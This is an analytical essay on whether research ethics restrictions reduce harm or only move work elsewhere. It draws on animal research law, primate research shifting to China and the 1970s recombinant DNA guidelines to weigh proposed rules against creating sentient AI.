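# When research ethics restrictions move work elsewhere: precedents and their lessons for rules on sentient AI

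## What displacement is and how to measure it

Governments and research funders sometimes restrict research on ethical or safety grounds by banning it, pausing it, refusing to fund it or requiring scientists to get approval before they begin. Since 1966 such restrictions have covered animal experiments, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources), in vitro fertilisation, embryonic stem cells, cosmetics testing, dangerous pathogens and the editing of human embryos. Some of the restricted work stopped, and some reappeared in another form or another place. Work that reappeared in another place counts as displacement if it would not have been done there without the restriction.

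We can therefore ask whether a rule like this has reduced the harm it was meant to prevent or only moved it elsewhere. The same question applies to proposals to stop people from creating AI systems that can suffer.

Work can move in four ways. Researchers can pursue the same aim with a technique the restriction does not cover (method substitution), or move the same work to a country or region with looser rules (relocation). They can also continue the same work with money the restriction does not apply to (funding substitution), or continue the same or similar work under a legal category the restriction does not reach (reclassification). A laboratory can combine these, for instance by using private money to work abroad.

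Criminologists have a similar scheme. *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five things offenders may change in response to a prevention effort: the time, place, target, tactics or type of crime. Research can also shift in time, since a pause may only postpone experiments. The guide does not count cases where new offenders replace those the police have arrested. That exclusion makes less sense for research. If a rule forces a team to drop a project and a rival laboratory takes it up as a result, the experiment and its harm still happen.

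### The accounting

Four quantities are enough for a first estimate.

- R is the amount of work that the rule removes, in whatever unit suits the case (experiments, papers, animals).
- h is the expected harm of one unit of that work.
- s, the displacement share, is the amount of displaced work divided by R.
- r, the harm ratio, is the expected harm of one unit of displaced work divided by h.

The rule prevents harm of R × h. The displaced work comes to s × R units, each with an expected harm of r × h, and this has to go back into the account. The net change in harm is therefore

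R × h × (s × r − 1)

and the rule reduces harm only when s × r is below 1.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a rule removes 100 experiments and that 30 reappear elsewhere, so that R = 100 and s = 0.3. If each displaced experiment does twice the harm of a restricted one (r = 2), the 30 do as much harm as 60 of the originals, and total harm falls by 40 percent. If each does five times the harm, the 30 do as much harm as 150 of the originals, and total harm rises by 50 percent. The break-even point is r = 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A rule can therefore stop most of the work it targets and still increase total harm, but only if the displaced work becomes much more harmful.

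The harm ratio can differ between routes. Of the 30 displaced experiments, 20 might switch to a method that does a tenth of the harm, while 10 move to a country where each does four times the harm. Together they would do as much harm as 42 of the original experiments (2 plus 40). Nearly all of that harm comes from the smaller group, which a figure for the total amount displaced would not show.

Climate economists call s the rate of carbon leakage. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines carbon leakage as the increase in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. Climate economists don't need r, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so any leakage rate below 100 percent leaves a net reduction in emissions. Even so, *Revisiting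 Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, describes the rate as still subject to significant uncertainty. Research lacks the national accounts and common unit that emissions have, and r is unknown as well, so anyone who offers a precise figure for displaced research is probably overconfident.

The share can also be negative. Criminologists call it a diffusion of benefits when crime drops in places or at times that the police did not target, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that many evaluations have found it. A research rule would have this effect if scientists in other countries adopted its standard voluntarily, or if funders grew wary of neighbouring topics. Counting only the work that appeared elsewhere would miss this effect.

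The formula leaves out the benefits of the research that stops, which a full judgement of any rule would have to include. It also treats h as positive, although some research in a restricted field may reduce harm elsewhere.

### Finding the counterfactual

R is the difference between the work that took place and the work that would have taken place without the rule. Nobody can observe the latter. Comparing the amount of work before and after the rule gives a poor estimate of R, because scientific fields also grow, shrink and change their methods for reasons unrelated to the rule.

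The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences comparison. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method to the 1840s and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. The investigator subtracts the change in an unrestricted field from the change in the restricted field over the same period. The difference is the effect of the rule if both fields would have changed by the same amount on average without it, an assumption known as parallel trends.

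A simple count of papers before and after a rule can miss the rule's effect. Suppose a restricted field produced 100 papers in the year before a rule and 120 in a later year, while a comparable unrestricted field went from 200 to 300. If the restricted field had also gained 100 papers, it would have reached 200, so by this comparison the rule removed 80.

Renson and Westreich (2025) stress in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* that parallel trends can hold in absolute numbers or in proportions, but usually not in both, and that there is typically no logical reason to prefer one. In the example, the unrestricted field grew by 100 papers, or by half. If the restricted field would also have grown by 100 papers, the rule removed 80. If it would have grown by half, to 150, the rule removed only 30. Suppose that 24 papers appear abroad that would not otherwise have been written there.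 With 80 papers lost, s is 0.3 and the break-even harm ratio is 3.3. With 30 lost, s is 0.8 and the ratio drops to 1.25. The same data could therefore be used to defend or attack the rule. Renson and Westreich conclude that the method deserves no more credit in advance than many other ways of analysing observational data, and that investigators have to defend its assumptions case by case. That seems right for research policy, where the fields being compared often differ in size.

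The choice of an unrestricted field for comparison matters just as much. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), a study of limits on embryonic stem cell funding, sets three conditions for this field. The rule must not affect it, it must have resembled the restricted field beforehand, and its later course must be a believable guide to what the restricted field would have done without the rule. Furman, Murray and Stern recommend asking scientists in both fields whether the match makes sense, because publication counts alone will not settle that question.

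Displacement tends to break the condition that the rule must not affect the comparison field, because the closest match to a restricted field is often the one its researchers can most easily switch to. If the 24 displaced papers had gone into the unrestricted field, they would be part of its 300. Without them it would have gained only 76, and the loss in the restricted field would come to 56 papers, not 80. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, works out this bias for policies with geographic boundaries. Once effects cross the border, the comparison group no longer shows the trend that would have occurred without the policy. A neighbouring country is therefore a risky comparison for measuring relocation, since the work may have gone there. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (November 2026), a paper on causal inference, adds that being close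 by does not guarantee parallel trends either.

Scientists who see a rule coming and leave the field a year early also distort the comparison, because the "before" figure then includes part of the rule's effect. Furman and colleagues therefore look for rules that surprised researchers, and they estimate the gap between the fields year by year to see whether it began before the rule took effect.

Even a good comparison of this kind yields only R. To find s, an investigator also has to compare what happened in the place where the work may have gone with what would have happened there without the rule. Furman and colleagues tracked later papers that cited a field's founding papers, and they acknowledge that this technique is very poor at detecting moves into entirely new lines of enquiry, a form that method substitution can take. Relocation is easier to trace because papers list their authors'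 addresses.

### Displaced, less scrutinised, more harmful

Common mistakes in claims about displacement include counting work that would have happened anyway, inferring cause from timing alone, and assuming that displaced work is worse.

A country with looser rules may have been building up a field for years before another country restricted it, so only the part of its output that the foreign restriction added belongs in s. The inventors of a technique that appears two years after a ban may have begun a decade earlier, or may have wanted something cheaper, so timing alone doesn't show that the ban prompted their work. Criminologists guard against part of this mistake by attributing displacement to a prevention effort only if crime fell in the target area. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* introduced a statistic based on this principle,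 which relates the change in crime in a surrounding zone to the change in the target area. Similarly, if research never declined where it was restricted, its growth elsewhere needs another explanation. Even a decline doesn't prove displacement, since both changes may have a common cause.

The police guide calls displacement "benign" when the new crimes do less harm than the old ones, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and "malign" when the shift makes matters worse. In its example of a benign case, crimes fall by 100 in the target area and rise by 50 in a comparison area, a net reduction of 50. In the notation above, s is 0.5 and r is 1. People who restrict a research method because it harms animals or destroys embryos often hope for benign displacement, in which scientists reach the same results without doing either. If that happens, s may be close to 1 while r is close to zero, and nearly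 all the harm disappears while nearly all the science continues. In such a case, a high displacement share is a sign that the restriction worked.

In *Redistributing Risk*, a critical essay on health and safety regulation, Whipple wrote that no one knew how often rules merely shift a risk, and acknowledged that many such measures, if not most, work without a conspicuous shift. Whipple also cited William Havender's example of the pesticide EDB, whose leading alternatives might be no safer and had not been studied as closely. The claim about the alternatives' safety is separate from the claim about how closely they had been studied.

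Weak oversight does not by itself show that research does more harm. Neural organoids, small clusters of human brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells, are an example. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural Organoids Ethical and Governance considerations* explains that they fall outside the United Kingdom's Human Tissue Act 2004, which does not cover material that scientists make from human cells outside the body. Organoid research therefore escapes one form of oversight that applies to other human tissue, but an organoid experiment may do no more harm than an experiment under the Act, or no harm at all. Weak oversight is a reason to be unsure about r, and to worry that nobody would step in if something went wrong, but showing that r is above 1 takes evidence about the work itself.

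### Sentience rules

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Consciousness is the capacity to have any experience at all, but usage varies. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) notes that in animal research the two terms mean essentially the same thing, with "sentience" signalling an ethical concern. A sentience rule is a restriction meant to prevent the creation or mistreatment of AI systems that may be sentient.

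Two kinds of system matter here. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain from its measured structure and activity. It behaves like the original because the same causes are at work inside it. A trained AI system, such as today's chatbots, gets its abilities from machine learning on data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

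Proposals for sentience rules are recent, so people on both sides have to argue from older restrictions. Supporters can point to fields in which scientists held back. Opponents predict displacement. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), for example, warns that severe limits could push the work into less regulated or hidden settings with minimal oversight. This warning is about s and scrutiny, and it leaves r open.

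Other objections sound like displacement but are different. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) rejects a moratorium partly because well-aimed research could help people avoid causing large-scale suffering to future AI systems, so some of the restricted work would have a negative h. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) points out that consciousness might emerge as a by-product when companies build more capable systems, whether or not anyone is studying it. Any resulting suffering would be serious, and a rule aimed only at consciousness research would not prevent it. But if the companies would have built the same systems without the rule, the rule did not displace anything.

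The worry about limits on brain emulation is that they might cause method substitution, with researchers and funders turning to trained AI systems instead. The harm ratio would then depend on how likely each kind of system is to be sentient, how many copies people run and how those copies fare, and there are no good estimates for any of these. The share would also be hard to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Even if all of them moved into machine learning, the change would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary growth of that far larger industry, and an investigator would have to trace individual laboratories and grants to find it.

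## Animal research rules since 1966 and the shift between species and countries

Laws on animal research are the closest precedent for a sentience rule, because legislators choose which animals to protect partly by asking which can suffer, and they do so while scientists still disagree about the answer. If the protected animals are too expensive or too slow to work with, a laboratory can switch species or move to a country that protects different animals.

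### Which animals the law covers

The US Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966 to protect dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits. In December 1970 it extended the Act to other warm-blooded animals, but let the Department of Agriculture (USDA) decide which ones to include. A year later the department wrote regulations that left out birds, along with the rats and mice that laboratories breed for research. Raloff, in *Science News*, put the exempt group at about 23 million animals, some 95 percent of those the Act was meant to protect.

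The department's reasons concerned its resources and existing oversight more than whether a mouse can suffer. In *Animal Welfare; Petition for Rulemaking* (1999), USDA cited a flat budget of about $9.2 million and about 73 inspectors. It estimated that covering rats and mice in 1990 would have added 2,324 research sites to the 2,410 it already regulated. It also estimated that at least 90 percent of the exempt animals already had some oversight, through the conditions on federal health grants or through voluntary accreditation.

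In January 1992 campaigners won a court ruling that the exclusion was arbitrary and unlawful, but the exclusion stayed in force because they lacked legal standing to sue, according to a history by the American Anti-Vivisection Society (AAVS, 2017). A second lawsuit led the department to agree in September 2000 to start writing rules for all three groups. Congress stopped it, first by barring the department from spending money on the change and then by writing the exclusion into the statute, through an amendment that Senator Jesse Helms attached to the 2002 farm bill. Animal People's *Congress delivers 9/11 to the Animal Welfare Act* (2002) complained that no committee had reviewed the amendment and nobody had debated it. Carbone (2021) points out in *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories* that the Act would protect a wild mouse brought into the laboratory but not the pups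 it has there.

The European Union chose which animals to protect more deliberately. Directive 2010/63, which member states have applied since January 2013, protects all live non-human vertebrates, including mammal foetuses in the last third of their development. It also protects live cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) because, according to its preamble, there is scientific evidence that they can feel pain and distress. Fish and amphibian larvae gain protection once they can feed independently. For zebrafish kept at about 28°C, the European Commission's reporting rules put that point at five days after fertilisation. Before then, a larva lives off its yolk, and scientists may experiment on it without the approval they would need for an adult, unless they plan to let it live past that point and expect it to suffer afterwards.

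In 2013 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the fish embryo test, a standard toxicity test that exposes zebrafish embryos to a chemical for 96 hours and ends a day before they would begin to count under the law. The legal cutoff may have encouraged the test's use, but German regulators were already using a similar test on waste water in 2005, so the Directive cannot have prompted the idea for it.

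### Counting rats and mice

USDA's annual totals of animals covered by the US Act fell from about 2.1 million in 1992 to 780,070 in 2017–18. It is much harder to establish whether the number of rats and mice rose to take their place, because no US agency publishes a national count of them.

Goodman, Chandna and Roe, who worked for the campaign group PETA, used freedom of information requests to get animal-use figures from the 25 institutions that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. *Trends in animal use at US research facilities* (2015) reports that animal use at these institutions rose by 72.7 percent between 1997 and 2012, mostly because they used more mice.

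The figures came from the "average daily inventory" that institutions send to NIH about every four years. Carbone, who spent 18 years preparing such reports for a university, thinks they probably show the trend reasonably well but reveal little about total use. NIH lets institutions report individual animals, occupied cages or an estimate based on cages. Institutions don't have to specify which, and they can change methods between reports. At ten institutions for which Carbone had both figures, annual use ranged from 1 times the daily inventory, which would mean that no animal was born, bought or killed all year, to 21.7 times.

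Carbone instead obtained the annual figures that 16 large institutions send to a private accreditation body. These institutions had used about 5.56 million rats and mice and 39,024 mammals covered by the Act, so rats and mice made up 99.3 percent of the total. If the same proportion held nationally, the 780,070 covered animals would imply about 111.5 million rats and mice a year. If rats and mice underwent painful procedures at the same rate as the covered animals, 44.5 million would have undergone them.

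The method is very sensitive to that percentage. Raising it from 99.3 to 99.6 moves the estimate from 111 million to 195 million. Carbone gives 21 million as the lower end of the range, although the lowest share in the sample, 97.3 percent, gives about 28 million. The total may be too high because it includes breeding animals and pups that staff killed for having the wrong genes, or too low because some institutions count cages and assume three mice per cage when the true turnover is closer to ten. It also leaves out companies and government laboratories, which may use a different mix of species.

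An earlier estimate by Taylor and colleagues, based on European statistics and publication rates, put total US animal use far lower, at 17.3 million in 2005 and 14.6 million in 2015. The 2015 figure is probably too low, because Carbone's 16 institutions alone reported more than a third of that number. The trend matters more than the total for assessing displacement, but the studies differ on its direction.

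European figures are more reliable because European law covers the commonly used species. *Fracture Healing Research*, a review of laboratory models for bone repair, cites a European total of 9 million animals in 2017, including 6 million mice and 1 million rats. Fish made up about 13 percent of that year's total in the Commission's statistics, or roughly 1.2 million. The total excludes zebrafish that scientists use and kill before their fifth day. Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, calculated in *USDA publishes 2015 Animal Research Statistics* (2016) that 93 percent of European animal research used species the US Act does not count.

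### Whether the rules caused the shift

American scientists may have chosen mice because mice became more useful for research, rather than to avoid inspectors. In 1989 geneticists produced the first mice with a chosen gene switched off, and for years they had no comparable technique for rabbits, dogs or monkeys.

Mice had the same legal exemption in 1997 as in 2012, so the exemption cannot by itself explain a 73 percent rise between those years, although it would have mattered more if covered species became more expensive to use. Mouse research also grew in countries that gave mice no such exemption. *Trends in Animal Use at US Research Facilities* (Chandna, 2015), a conference abstract for the same study, listed Britain and Germany among the countries that had reported increased animal use. According to Science 2.0, PETA itself said the American pattern mirrored international reports of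 more mice being used for genetic modification.

The exemption also frees most laboratories from only some oversight, because scientists with federal health grants must follow animal care standards for mice too. They do avoid government inspections and published reports, which may matter to an institution that fears bad publicity. Carbone has met administrators and scientists who knew that using more covered animals would invite inspections, but he calls this evidence anecdotal and says nobody can tell how much avoiding inspections affects the choice of species.

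A rough comparison is possible with Germany, where rats and mice made up 97.9 percent of mammals in basic research in 2018, or about 47 for each mammal of another species. The ratio in Carbone's American sample was about 142 to one. Avoidance of the rules might explain part of that gap, but so might the American practice of counting mice that never entered an experiment.

The decline in covered species is just as hard to explain. USDA counted more of these animals in 1992 than in the early 1970s, so two decades of regulation had not reduced their numbers. The numbers fell after stricter rules took effect around 1990, but genetically modified mice were coming into use at the same time. Better tools probably account for most of the growth in mouse use, with the exemption adding an unknown and perhaps small amount.

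### Relative replacement

*The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), by William Russell and Rex Burch, introduced the aims of replacing, reducing and refining animal experiments. It used "relative replacement" for experiments that still need animals but cause them no distress, such as an operation on an animal that never wakes from the anaesthetic. People now also use the phrase for replacing one animal with another they think less sentient, such as a monkey with a mouse or a mouse with a young fish larva. Article 13 of the EU Directive encourages such swaps. When several methods would answer the question, it favours those that use the fewest animals, involve the animals least able to suffer and cause the least pain. These criteria can conflict, since the less sentient option may need many more animals.

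Suppose a team could use 300 genetically modified mice instead of 20 monkeys for a project. If each monkey has a moral weight of 1 and each mouse 0.05, the same procedure matters a twentieth as much when done to a mouse. Switching to mice then reduces weighted suffering from 20 to 15, or by a quarter.

Breeding adds to the mouse project's total. If only one pup in four inherits the right genes, the team has to breed 1,200 mice to get 300, and 900 are surplus. If a surplus pup, which staff kill young, suffers a fifth as much as a mouse in the experiment, the surplus adds 900 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 9. That raises the mouse project's score to 24, so the swap has increased weighted suffering by a fifth. The swap would break even at a mouse weight of about 0.042, and nobody can measure moral weights precisely enough to distinguish 0.042 from 0.05.

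The team might instead use 5,000 zebrafish larvae under five days old, which European law in effect gives a weight of zero. If each larva has a 1 percent chance of being sentient, and would have a weight of 0.02 if it were, the project scores 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1, a large improvement on 20 monkeys. At a 20 percent chance, it scores 20 and the improvement disappears.

The main dispute is therefore over the weights. Critics suspect that people rank animals by their resemblance to humans and call the result a scale of sentience. Fish are the best-known case. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected acid or bee venom into the lips of trout. The trout then took much longer to resume feeding and rocked from side to side, and some of those given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel. Sneddon thought this looked like pain. Brian Key argued in 2016 that fish lack the brain structures that pain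 requires, so the behaviour must have another explanation. European legislators had to decide before the scientists agreed, and they chose to protect adult fish.

Relative replacement is most persuasive when the new animal is much less sentient and laboratories use about as many animals as before. It is weakest when the new animal is cheap, because a laboratory can then afford to use thousands and has little reason to use fewer.

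### The end of chimpanzee research

Chimpanzee research is an example of what can happen when a restriction covers almost the whole field. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that most research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. NIH decided in 2013 to retire most of its chimpanzees and in 2015 to retire the rest. The last are now due to go to a sanctuary, according to *NIH Will Move the Last Chimpanzees Used in Experiments to Sanctuary* (2026), a release from the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns against animal experiments.

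Researchers could hardly move the work abroad, since by 2011 the committee knew of only one other country, Gabon, where scientists still did invasive research on chimpanzees. The hardest work to replace was on a hepatitis C vaccine, because the virus readily infects only humans and chimpanzees. The committee split over whether that work still needed chimpanzees. Researchers have since relied on cell cultures, on mice with transplanted human liver cells and on a related virus that infects rats. The liver-cell mice date from 2001 and a practical way to grow the virus in culture from 2005, so NIH's later decision could at most have increased their use. Drugs that cure hepatitis C also made the vaccine less urgent when they reached the market soon after the committee reported.

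### Monkey research and China

Monkey research is the usual example of relocation. The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging* (2021) reported that the number of monkeys used in research had been flat or falling for five years in Europe and America, while monkey research was growing in China and Japan. The number of Chinese businesses breeding macaques for laboratories rose from 10 in 2004 to 34 in 2013. Foreign scientists did go to China, but for a variety of reasons.

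Anna Wang Roe, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, cited red tape when closing the laboratory there to run a new institute at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. Roe estimated that the laboratory spent a quarter of its time documenting the drugs it gave its monkeys, as regulations required. Zhejiang also offered a budget of $25 million over five years. Li Xiao-Jiang, a geneticist at Emory University in Atlanta, took a second post in Beijing because monkey research cost less there. By Li's figures, buying a monkey and keeping it for a year cost $13,300 in the United States ($6,000 plus $20 a day) and about $2,800 in China ($1,000 plus $5 a day). Robert Desimone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who helped set up a centre in Shenzhen without leaving MIT, was struck by how quickly the project moved. The city's mayor donated a building two months after they met.

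Nikos Logothetis, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, left after a campaign by activists. In 2014 one of them took a job in the laboratory and secretly filmed its monkeys, and Logothetis's family received death threats. Logothetis announced in 2015 that the team would switch to rodents, a court dismissed the animal welfare case in December 2018, and the move to China followed in 2020 (Speaking of Research, *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China*, 2020). Research Professional News reported that Logothetis attributed the decision to stop primate research partly to a lack of institutional support. The Max Planck Society replied that Logothetis alone had made the decision and that it still supported primate research. Germany had not banned the work, so this is more a case of protest, and perhaps of a timid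 employer, than of legal restriction.

Regulation is a main reason only in Roe's account. All four are prominent people who talked to journalists, and others may prefer to keep quiet. Franz-Josef Kaup of the German Primate Center, quoted in Mice Times' *Experiments in East Asia* (2016), said British drug companies had probably outsourced monkey studies to Asia, but it was difficult to prove where and how. Kaup also said monkey numbers in German pharmaceutical studies were fairly stable, which suggests that little of this German work had moved to China. *Call for more animal welfare controls in Chinese research* (2016), a press release from the Australian National University, includes the blunter claim that European researchers left for China because of EU rules. The timing gives that claim only limited support. The number of monkeys in European research fell by 28 percent between 2008 and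 2011, before the Directive applied, though some laboratories may have acted early in anticipation.

Most of the growth in China's primate research came from within the country. The government made developing primate models of disease a national goal in its 2011 five-year plan, and The Economist attributes most of the growth in East Asia to countries building up their own programmes. Some experienced scientists may have moved to China because of Western rules, but the Chinese centres would probably exist anyway.

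Export bans can also shift the supply of research monkeys between countries. India was the main source until 1978, when its prime minister banned exports of rhesus macaques, apparently for a mix of conservation, welfare and religious reasons. China took over much of the trade, according to ChinaTalk's *The Monkey Supply Chain*, so an earlier ethical restriction helped create the industry that later attracted Western scientists. In 2020, China stopped exports as part of a Covid-19 ban on the wildlife trade. US imports of one macaque species fell by 20 percent, Fortune (2023) reported. The Economist warned that suppliers in Vietnam and Cambodia used methods closer to taking monkeys from the wild, which is more traumatic for the animals and gives less reliable results. If buyers turned to those suppliers, the harm ratio for that part of the trade was probably above 1, although the cause was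 a public health measure.

China has also lost much of its price advantage. Sixth Tone reported that the price of a laboratory monkey there rose from 15,000 yuan in late 2016 to 62,000 yuan (about $9,600) during the pandemic. Peng (2026), in *China's lab monkey prices hit Covid-era highs on new drug R&D demand*, reported that prices were back at those levels in July 2026 and that some researchers had put studies on hold because breeders had no monkeys left to sell.

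It is uncertain whether monkeys fare worse in China. By 2016, most of the new Chinese centres had international accreditation for animal care or were seeking it, and visiting scientists were generally satisfied with conditions. Some of the experiments are more troubling. Chinese laboratories have bred monkeys with the mutation behind Rett syndrome, a severe brain disorder, and one such monkey sat listless and unresponsive while its normal twin climbed over it. The Economist found no American or European laboratory that maintained a line of genetically modified monkeys. This is evidence of harm, but it belongs in the harm ratio only if Western restrictions caused the experiments, and China's own plans explain most of them.

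Even reports of individual moves need checking. In November 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Doris Tsao, a Berkeley neuroscientist known for her work on monkeys, was leaving to open a laboratory in Hangzhou. She is instead joining the Astera Institute and staying in California, according to The Transmitter's *Contrary to news report, Doris Tsao ‘not moving to China’* (2026).

### Paying for replacements, 2025 and 2026

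Britain has funded alternatives to animal experiments through a national centre since 2004, and NIH has funded research on organs-on-chips, small devices that hold living human cells, since about 2012. Both governments gave such alternatives more prominence in their policies in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 NIH said it intended to reduce the use of animals in the research it funds, and in July it stopped issuing funding calls that supported only animal models. In September 2026 NIH (2026) announced $88 million for ten construction projects to advance alternative methods, from a programme that had often paid for animal facilities. It is also setting up a laboratory for automated experiments on organoids. Britain's November 2025 strategy, *Replacing animals in science*, sets targets for particular tests, including a cut of at least 35 percent by 2030 in the use of dogs and monkeys to study how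 drugs pass through the body.

Some American monkey research has stopped outright. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention closed its primate programme, reportedly on the orders of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Scientific American's *CDC to End Monkey Research Program* quotes a primate researcher as saying that the agency's studies were a very small proportion of the US total. NIH still funds all seven of its national primate research centres, but The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026) reports that NIH approached one about becoming a sanctuary.

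There is little evidence yet of where any of this work has gone. Two of the centres have dropped "primate" from their names. One of them, in Washington state, told The Transmitter that funding decisions seemed to depend on a single word and that it wanted reviewers to look more closely at its work. Changing a name doesn't move any experiments, but it suggests how an institution might present similar work under a safer label. If American monkey research does shrink, it will be hard to tell whether ethical objections or funding cuts caused the decline. The American Society of Primatologists' *Joint ASP/APV Statement on budgetary reductions and structural changes within the NIH* warns of caps of 15 to 30 percent on overhead payments that often run at around 80 percent for primate centres. Those caps would reduce the centres' funding even if nobody objected to their experiments.

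Replacement methods can also create new uses for animals. Rise for Animals' *NIH Is Investing in NAMs, But Will Animals Be Spared?* (2026), from a group that opposes animal research, describes a Stanford experiment on mice engineered to grow without most of their cerebral cortex. The researchers replaced the missing tissue with human brain organoids, and three months later human tissue made up more than 90 percent of the cortex in the surviving mice. These mice then underwent tests that included electric shocks to the feet. *Nature* published the study a week before NIH announced its new funding, so the funding cannot have caused it. But the study shows that money for organoids need not reduce the number of animals in laboratories, and that the resulting animals may be harder to place on a scale of sentience.

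In the same September announcement, NIH asked institutions whether they could report each year how many vertebrates they use. Even if they agree, the first annual counts will come after the replacement programmes have begun.

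## United States limits on recombinant DNA and embryo research, 1974 to 1996

The federal rules on recombinant DNA and human embryos introduced in the 1970s applied mainly to research the government paid for, whereas American animal welfare law depends on which species a laboratory keeps. Scientists with private money could therefore work outside the rules. Most private genetics laboratories followed them anyway, but private fertility clinics had few rules to follow, because the government did not fund IVF research and never finished writing standards for it.

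### From a pause to guidelines

In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, suggested that a graduate student, Janet Mertz, splice DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the combination into bacteria. Mertz described the plan at a course in 1971, and Robert Pollack, an instructor there, telephoned Berg to argue against it. He and others feared that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. Berg dropped the experiment, but scientists worried again in 1973, when Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed a practical way to splice genes into bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer wanted a national study of the danger. Two of them wrote a letter, quoted in Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, warning that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public".

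A National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg called on scientists in July 1974 to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. In February 1975 about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions. On the day the meeting ended, an NIH committee adopted the meeting's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. Cook-Deegan knew of no laboratory that had broken the voluntary pause when he wrote *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for the national bioethics commission that was considering human cloning in 1997.

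Scientists remained free to work on related techniques. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, notes that methods for reading DNA and for building it chemically improved considerably in the meantime. Some of this progress was coincidence, though it looks like method substitution. Har Gobind Khorana's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a complete artificial gene in 1976, after nine years of work by 24 postdoctoral researchers, so the project was well under way before anyone proposed a pause.

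NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They sorted experiments by presumed danger and set a level of physical containment for each, from P1, close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, the equivalent of a biological weapons laboratory. Some years later, Talbot still described the risks as hypothetical in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

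The guidelines bound scientists who took federal money, but companies could legally ignore them. Over several years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the field, and none passed. Lawyers advising the government agreed that, without a statute, the President could not extend the rules to private laboratories by executive order. According to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), work on insulin began before federal guidelines existed for large-scale or commercial production.

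Cities could go further than NIH. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a moratorium on the experiments that required the most containment. After a bitter debate, it lifted the moratorium in early 1977 and passed an ordinance applying the NIH guidelines, with some additions, to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it.

Elsewhere, most private laboratories followed the guidelines voluntarily. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists complied at first because they feared the hazard, and later because they could lose the public's trust if they broke the guidelines. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who had helped write the guidelines, followed them even though he thought the dangers were imaginary.

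One of the two breaches that Cook-Deegan counts took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria take up and copy, to put the rat gene for insulin into bacteria. An NIH committee had approved this plasmid, but the director had not yet certified it, and Ullrich apparently did not know the difference between approval and certification when the work began. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid that was technically inferior and less safe. NIH certified the first plasmid that July. The rule made the work slightly riskier, so r was above 1, although there is no sign that either plasmid harmed anyone.

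### The race to make human insulin

At the time, people with diabetes used insulin from cattle and pigs. Once the guidelines were in place, three groups set out to get the bacterium *E. coli* to make human insulin.

Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and a group under William Rutter and Howard Goodman at UCSF copied the natural gene. They extracted messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions, from rat pancreatic cells. They used an enzyme to make DNA from the RNA, spliced the DNA into a plasmid and put the plasmid into bacteria. They planned to do the same with human cells once the method worked. The third group built its gene from chemicals, using the known sequence of amino acids in insulin. Genentech, which Boyer had founded in 1976 with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson, paid for this work at Boyer's UCSF laboratory and at City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles.

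The guidelines affected the two methods very differently. For rat genes, scientists needed a laboratory with controlled air, a change of clothes and monitored waste. For natural human DNA, they needed P4 containment, which hardly any laboratory outside the military had. According to Stern, the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA at all. Yansura, a scientist who joined Genentech during the race, gave a slightly different reason in an oral history. He recalled that a synthetic gene counted as non-human because its makers had used different codons, the three-letter units of the genetic code, and had left out parts of the natural gene. The bacteria would make a human hormone either way, and Yansura thought the distinction absurd in some respects. By both accounts, Genentech could therefore work in a rented corner of a warehouse in South San Francisco.

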